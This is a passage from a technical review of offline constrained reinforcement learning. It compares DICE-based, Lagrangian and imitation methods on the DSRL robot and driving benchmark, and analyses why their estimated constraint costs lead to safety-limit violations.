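*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) describes DualDICE as estimating w for a given policy without knowing how the logged policy chose its actions. IHOPE starts from the policy correction, as the new method does, but solves a less stable min-max problem. The state factor clearly helps, although the test measures errors in reward rather than constraint cost and doesn't include FQE.

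The full algorithm, CORSDICE, repeatedly runs SemiDICE on the reward minus λ times the constraint cost, estimates w(x), and updates λ. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks from a shared benchmark, while COptiDICE exceeded the limit on average in each of the three groups of tasks. A version of CORSDICE with a diffusion-model policy met tighter limits on all 26 tasks in a second test.

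These results partly reflect selection, since Kim and colleagues tried different values of α and reported the highest reward among the agents that met the limit in the simulator. The baselines had the same tuning budget, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a designer with only logged data can't choose α this way.

### Projecting onto the limit

COPO, the method Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022) propose in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, first learns a policy for the reward alone and estimates its occupancy. It then looks for the policy that meets the limit and whose occupancy is closest to that estimate, using a distance measure the designer chooses.

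The nearest policy isn't necessarily the best one. If a slow driver and a parked car are equally far from the fast driver under the chosen distance, the projection could replace the fast driver with either one, even though the parked car never finishes.

Polosky and colleagues criticise the 2019 game for relying on a point estimate of the constraint cost. They instead give a confidence bound on a combination of the constraint cost and the distance from the first policy. In large samples, a 95% bound uses a tolerance ξ of 3.84. Their guarantee for finite datasets requires a much larger ξ, over 12,000 for 100,000 records and three function classes of dimension 10. If weights can reach 10 and the cost per step can reach 1, the guarantee then adds at least 2.2 to the bound. No average cost can exceed 1, so the guarantee is of little use for datasets of that size. They report state-of-the-art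 results on discrete and continuous control tasks.

*DexDICE* (2026) applies distribution correction to imitation. It matches high-performing demonstrations using only states and actions that also occur in safe ones. Because it doesn't limit how often the policy uses them, the policy needn't copy the slow habits of safe demonstrators. But it also doesn't cap expected cost, so if a safe driver on the gravel track occasionally cuts the corner, the learned driver may cut it every time.

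### Where the evaluation error enters

COptiDICE doesn't fit a sequence of regressions, each to targets computed from the previous one. Errors can still build up over the horizon through the flow conditions, although *Beyond Hard Constraints* credits DICE methods with avoiding the compounding errors of value-based learning.

Let F(x) be the visits that the weights assign to state x, minus the starts and discounted arrivals they imply. Let V(x) be the expected discounted constraint cost from x onwards under the extracted policy. If extraction is exact, then

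estimated average constraint cost − true value = Σ_x F(x)V(x).

For the driver who always cuts, the policy correction gives F = 0.2 on the road, where V is 0.67, and F = −0.2 on the gravel, where V is 1.33. The formula gives an error of −0.13, which is the difference between 0.2 and 0.33. With γ = 0.99 and a constraint cost of up to 1 per step, V can reach 100. Flow errors whose absolute values sum to 0.01 can then change the estimated average cost by 0.5.

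FQE's error comes from the one-step errors of the Q function, including errors at next actions that may not be in the logs. COptiDICE's estimate doesn't require a value for an unseen action, because v depends only on the state and the weights apply only to logged actions. Its errors come from the weights, which affect the estimates of every cost, whereas FQE fits each cost separately.

Like the game, COptiDICE tends to select solutions whose costs it underestimates. Its upper bound accounts for some noise in the data but not for this selection. A final check with FQE on held-out episodes has an extra benefit here because it evaluates the extracted policy itself, including any changes from extraction that the weights don't reflect.

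## How offline Lagrangian methods perform on shared benchmarks

Xu and colleagues, who had a competing method, tested the 2019 algorithm on three robot tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares seven learners on 38 simulated tasks, a collection known as DSRL. The comparison omits the 2019 algorithm but includes two relatives, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which also adjust a multiplier according to estimated costs.

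### Tasks, data and scores

Twenty-one tasks use the Safety Gymnasium simulator. In 16, a point robot or a small car has to reach goals, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles. In the other five, a walking or swimming robot has to stay under a speed limit. Eight tasks use Bullet Safety Gym, where a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs along a corridor or follows a circle. The last nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive, with three kinds of road, three traffic densities, and costs for collisions, leaving the road and speeding.

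For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained several constrained learners in the simulator while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They pooled the episodes and removed some of those with similar total reward and cost. The driving data come from rule-based drivers of varying aggressiveness. The full collection has about 75,000 episodes, with between 651 and 5,728 per task. The benchmark data cover everything from cautious to reckless behaviour, and Liu and colleagues kept the learners' action noise high to add variety, so real logs would usually be less helpful.

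Each method trains nine policies per task, one for each combination of three cost thresholds and three random seeds. The thresholds are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Each policy then runs for 20 episodes in the simulator. Its normalised cost is its average undiscounted cost divided by the threshold, and a method counts as safe on a task if the average over its nine policies is below 1. Rewards are scaled so that 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and a policy scores below 0 if its return is lower than the lowest recorded.

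### A multiplier with a PID controller

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each combine an existing offline learner with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. BCQ trains a generative model on the logged actions and chooses among the actions this model proposes. BEAR limits how far the policy's actions may stray from the logged ones. In both BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, the policy maximises its estimated reward minus λ times its estimated constraint cost.

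A PID controller, a standard device in engineering, sets λ. If e_t is the estimated constraint cost minus the threshold at update t, then in its basic form

λ_t = max(0, K_P e_t + K_I Σ_{s ≤ t} e_s + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})).

The three terms respond to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change. Liu and colleagues set the gains K_P, K_I and K_D to 0.1, 0.003 and 0.001. If the excess stays at 10, the first term is 1 and the second grows by 0.03 per update, reaching 3 after 100 updates. If the excess then disappears, the first term drops to zero, but the second stays at 3 until the estimate falls below the limit.

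With only the middle term, the controller is essentially the gradient rule from the game, with a step size of 0.003. The other two terms make the multiplier react sooner and swing less. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed the method in 2020 for learners that can run their policy and measure its cost. An offline learner has to estimate that cost instead, so the controller cannot correct an error in the estimate.

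### How often the methods break the limit

The table gives average reward, then average normalised cost. CPQ, a pessimistic method, assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions, and COptiDICE reweights the data. The constrained decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from a desired reward and cost. The last two rows show plain imitation of all logged episodes and of only those within the limit.

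| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39, 2.70 | 0.48, 3.80 | 0.02, 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37, 2.65 | 0.55, 2.55 | 0.58, 2.77 |
| Decision transformer | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| Imitating all episodes | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
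| Imitating safe episodes | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |

A few extreme tasks distort these averages. BCQ-Lag's cost on the half-cheetah is 18.2 times the limit, which makes up a quarter of its total for Safety Gymnasium. Its median there is 2.13, well below the mean of 3.29. Counting tasks is more informative, with a reward below 0.1 taken as almost nothing:

| Method | Over the limit | Within it, almost no reward | Within it, some reward |
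|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 24 | 9 | 5 |
| CPQ | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| Decision transformer | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| Imitating all episodes | 31 | 0 | 7 |
| Imitating safe episodes | 7 | 5 | 26 |

The first four methods break the limit in 102 of 152 cases. Only five of those are within 10% of the limit, so borderline results have little effect on the count.

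BCQ-Lag is hardly safer than imitating all the logged data, which ignores the cost limit. It exceeds the limit on 30 tasks, compared with 31 for imitation, and its average costs are about the same, so the multiplier seems to have had almost no effect.

BEAR-Lag and CPQ are too cautious on some tasks and exceed the cost limits on others. On the driving tasks, both stay within every limit but get almost no reward, and CPQ's return is below the worst logged return. On the robot tasks, BEAR-Lag breaks 24 of 29 limits. CPQ's cost reaches 12.5 times the limit on one button task, but it has no cost and no reward when the four-legged robot has to follow a circle.

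Imitating only the safe episodes does best, although it estimates no values and has no multiplier. Liu and colleagues' table shows seven violations for this method, including a cost 3.4 times the limit on a car task, although their text says it keeps costs below the limit on all tasks. On four tasks, all seven methods exceed the limit.

### What later papers add

Later papers mostly reprint these scores. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that they took nearly all their baseline results from Liu and colleagues. The figures for CPQ and COptiDICE in *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) match the 2023 figures exactly. The three papers therefore don't provide independent evidence about the baselines.

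A reprinted score also keeps any weakness in the original run. Liu and colleagues complain that a poor implementation of constrained policy optimisation led many earlier papers to report results for it that were too low. The reprinted scores for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag could also be too low, because these papers don't test whether better tuning would improve the two methods.

In the 2023 table, CPQ exceeds the limit on four of the eight Bullet tasks and earns almost no reward on two others. In the tight-limit comparison mentioned earlier, it exceeds the limit on three tasks and earns almost no reward on three others.

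The new methods do much better on the tasks reported in their papers. LSPC, by Koirala and colleagues, uses no multiplier. It trains a generative model that turns random codes into actions, giving more weight to logged actions with low estimated cost. A second network then picks the code with the highest expected reward from a small region around the centre, where the model's actions are most typical. LSPC's normalised cost is below 1 on all 28 tasks tested. On the driving tasks, its average reward is 0.72, compared with 0.18 for imitating safe episodes. On the robot tasks, its reward is only slightly higher than imitation's (0.40 against 0.38 in Safety Gymnasium and 0.54 against 0.52 in Bullet), but its costs are well below.

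The choice of tasks helps these results, since LSPC's 28 tasks leave out three of the four on which all the 2023 methods failed. On the fourth, where a ball runs along a corridor, LSPC had zero cost and a reward of 0.14.

LexiSafe trains one network in alternating steps, first to lower the cost and then to raise the reward with a penalty on cost. Its cost stays below 1 on all 12 tasks tested, which also exclude those three. Its average reward is 0.79 on the speed-limit tasks, compared with 0.77 for LSPC, and 0.61 on seven Bullet tasks, compared with 0.54 for LSPC.

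LexiSafe has a multiplier, but as described it doesn't depend on how the new policy behaves. Each update adds the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, multiplied by a small step size. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating that cost from a random batch of the logged data, which measures the logged drivers rather than the new policy. If those drivers exceed the limit on average, the multiplier keeps rising throughout training, however cautious the new policy becomes. If their average is below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero even when the new policy is dangerous. LexiSafe's good scores are therefore weak evidence that Lagrangian updates work.

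Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without a Lagrange multiplier. They train a transformer to imitate logged actions, with a fixed bonus for estimated reward and a fixed penalty for estimated cost. In deployment, they use the same estimates to rule out actions that seem to exceed the cost limit. They report consistent improvements over strong baselines across all 38 tasks, and they can change the limit without retraining. But the method relies on a learned cost estimate, so an action whose cost is underestimated would pass the final check.

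Kim and colleagues' CORSDICE met the limit on average on all 38 tasks. This is the best evidence that a Lagrange multiplier can work, although they tuned the method in the simulator.

### Too low, then too high

Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to errors in the estimated constraint cost, as do Hu and colleagues. As with COptiDICE, the size of the estimate matters, not just how it ranks actions.

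Suppose the cost limit is 20 and the true cost is 50, but the estimate stays at 15. The estimated cost is then 5 below the limit, so λ is zero and BCQ-Lag becomes plain BCQ. This would explain why its costs resemble those of an unconstrained learner.

Suppose the estimates are too high, so that every policy the learner can reach appears to exceed the limit by 1. If the controller updates at each gradient step, its middle term reaches 300 after 100,000 steps, the shortest training run in the benchmark. The learner would then give up as much as 3 units of reward to reduce the estimated cost by 0.01. A cap would stop this growth, but a multiplier stuck at a high cap would have much the same effect.

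Learned Q functions usually discount later costs, while DSRL's limits apply to undiscounted totals, so even perfect estimates can lead the controller to accept a policy that exceeds the limit. For example, with a limit of 20, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, a designer might set the discounted limit to 2, which is the discounted value of a cost of 20 spread evenly over the episode. A policy with a cost of 60 spread evenly over the second half exceeds the real limit threefold, but its discounted value from the start is only 0.08, or 4% of the discounted limit.

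The cycling of the last policy, described earlier, probably isn't the main cause of the violations. If each run's final policy were a random point in a cycle whose average cost equals the limit, the normalised costs should average about 1 over many runs. But BCQ-Lag's average is between 2 and 3.3 in every family of tasks.

Neither explanation fits ten of the 102 violations, in which the policy also earned almost no reward. For example, BEAR-Lag scored −0.47 with the ball in the corridor and reached five times the limit. A multiplier that is too low should still let the learner collect reward, so in these cases the learner may have failed to learn the task.

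### Experiments that test the explanation

The direct test would be to record the estimated cost, the true cost and the multiplier together. No experiment in these papers does this, but several change one part of the chain.

Liu and colleagues corrupted the data by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as having low cost and high reward. CPQ's costs on the Safety Gymnasium tasks rose sharply, as one would expect if it now underestimated the cost of reckless behaviour. Its reward also fell, so the false records did more than make it take risks. When they removed part of the data in another test, most methods had higher costs, and BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive.

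They also removed the most rewarding episodes from the low-cost half of the data, so that high reward appeared only together with high cost. On the Bullet tasks, this usually led to policies with high reward and high cost. Removing the most rewarding episodes from the high-cost half made the policies safer. The learners favored whichever behavior earned the most reward in the data, and their constraints did not fully correct for this.

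The circle tasks give a rough check on whether errors build up over time. Bullet and Safety Gymnasium both have a car that drives in circles, with almost the same task definition, but an episode lasts 300 steps in Bullet and 500 shorter steps in Safety Gymnasium. BCQ-Lag's cost is 1.9 times the limit in Bullet and 5.3 and 6.6 times the limit in the two Safety Gymnasium versions, even though the limits there are twice as high. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer horizon. Errors in the cost estimate can't be the whole reason, because a policy trained to imitate safe episodes, without estimating costs, also does worse in Safety Gymnasium, where its cost rises from 0.84 times the limit to 1.4 and 3.4 times.

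In the O3SRL experiments described earlier, a higher cap on the multiplier brought costs below the limit, but Yang and colleagues found that larger penalties did not reliably reduce violations on one of the driving tasks. They used implicit Q-learning, an offline learner that evaluates only logged actions, and subtracted crash and speeding costs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward. They kept the weight on speeding at 1 and raised the weight on crashes as high as 5,000, but no setting gave a satisfactory policy. A multiplier that is too low cannot explain that result. The learner may have misjudged which actions lead to crashes, or the very large penalties may have made training unstable.

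In an ablation, Koirala and colleagues trained LSPC's cost estimates with a lopsided loss meant to discourage underestimation, then replaced it with an ordinary squared error. The reward-seeking policy had higher costs with the squared error. However, the lopsided loss as printed lowers the estimates, so this result may not show that cautious estimates prevent violations. If two logged actions are equally common in a state and have costs of 0 and 10, the squared error gives the state a value of 5 and the printed loss gives 3. The version in *LexiSafe* gives the more cautious estimate of 7. Unless the code differs from the formula, the safer policy came from the lower estimates. It may be safer because the lower value assumes the car will choose well in the next state, which makes it easier to tell which action leads somewhere safe.

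So estimation error is a plausible explanation for the constraint violation and fits the data experiments, but these papers do not measure how much of the violation it accounts for.

### What an average below 1 can hide

The benchmark's safety test averages normalised cost over three thresholds, which can hide a violation. Suppose a method has a cost of 17 at every threshold. Its normalised costs at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40 are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest threshold by 70%.

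This matters for LSPC, which doesn't use the threshold in training, so the same policies are compared with all three limits. An average above 0.583 then implies a violation of the tightest limit. LSPC's average is 0.60 for the drone that follows a circle and 0.62 for one of the pushing tasks. Those correspond to costs of about 10.3 and 21.3, slightly above the tightest limits of 10 and 20. LSPC therefore meets the tightest limit on 26 of its 28 tasks instead of all 28, which is still a very good result.

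Averaging over seeds can also hide violations, as it did for O3SRL's drone in the corridor. Liu and colleagues' tables don't include the spread across seeds, which would reveal such violations.

Researchers disagree about how to read costs below the limit. Yang and colleagues argue that only feasibility matters, so a cost of 0.9 is as good as 0.1. This follows from the definition of the constrained problem, but it assumes the measured average is exact. LexiSafe's average cost for the swimming robot is 0.92, and an average that close to the limit of 1 can easily include violations at the tightest threshold or from some seeds. This is a good reason to prefer a method with a cost of 0.1 for a dangerous task.

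They also disagree about thresholds. Liu and colleagues retrain most methods for each threshold. Hu and colleagues consider this need to retrain a serious weakness of Lagrangian methods, since a user may want a stricter threshold after deployment. Koirala and colleagues let the user adjust LSPC's caution by changing the size of the region from which it picks its codes. But the size that corresponds to a cost of 10 isn't known in advance, so this only shifts the problem from setting the threshold to setting the size.

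Tuning is another problem, because researchers can choose their settings using the same simulator that scores the policies. Koirala and colleagues normally restrict the codes to a range of 0.25 around the centre. On seven of the eight Bullet tasks, they relaxed this to 0.6 to improve performance against the baselines, since LSPC's costs were low enough to allow it. They could know that only from running the policies. Yang and colleagues tuned their settings by hand, but the 2023 tests used a single set of controller gains for BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Part of the improvement since then may come from more tuning.

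### What the benchmark does not test

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag return one final policy after a fixed number of gradient steps, whereas the 2019 theorem applies to a mixture of policies that has passed the duality-gap test. Nobody has checked whether these datasets meet the theorem's coverage and completeness assumptions, so constraint violations by these methods don't refute it. Good results wouldn't confirm the theorem either, because a method can do well here for other reasons, such as staying close to logs that contain many safe episodes.

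The benchmark also has only one limit per task, so it doesn't test how methods trade slack between limits, which the racing experiment was partly meant to show. Yang and colleagues did separate the crash and speeding costs on one driving task, and their method met both limits whichever one it put first.

Chance plays a large part in the goal, button and push tasks because the starting layout is random. Some episodes have high reward and low cost only because nothing stood between the robot and its goal. A learner that imitates safe episodes also copies these lucky ones, even though the policy that produced them may not have been careful.

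Most importantly, the published scores come from running each policy in the simulator and omit the constraint cost that the method predicted. A designer with only logs would have only that prediction to go on. If BCQ-Lag predicted a cost of 15 on a task where the measured cost was 50, the error would be worth knowing even if a later version happened to be safe. The data for this comparison already exist. One could run the 2019 game on the same logs with a coarse list of actions, keep the whole mixture of policies, and publish the estimated gap and the estimated constraint cost alongside the measured cost.
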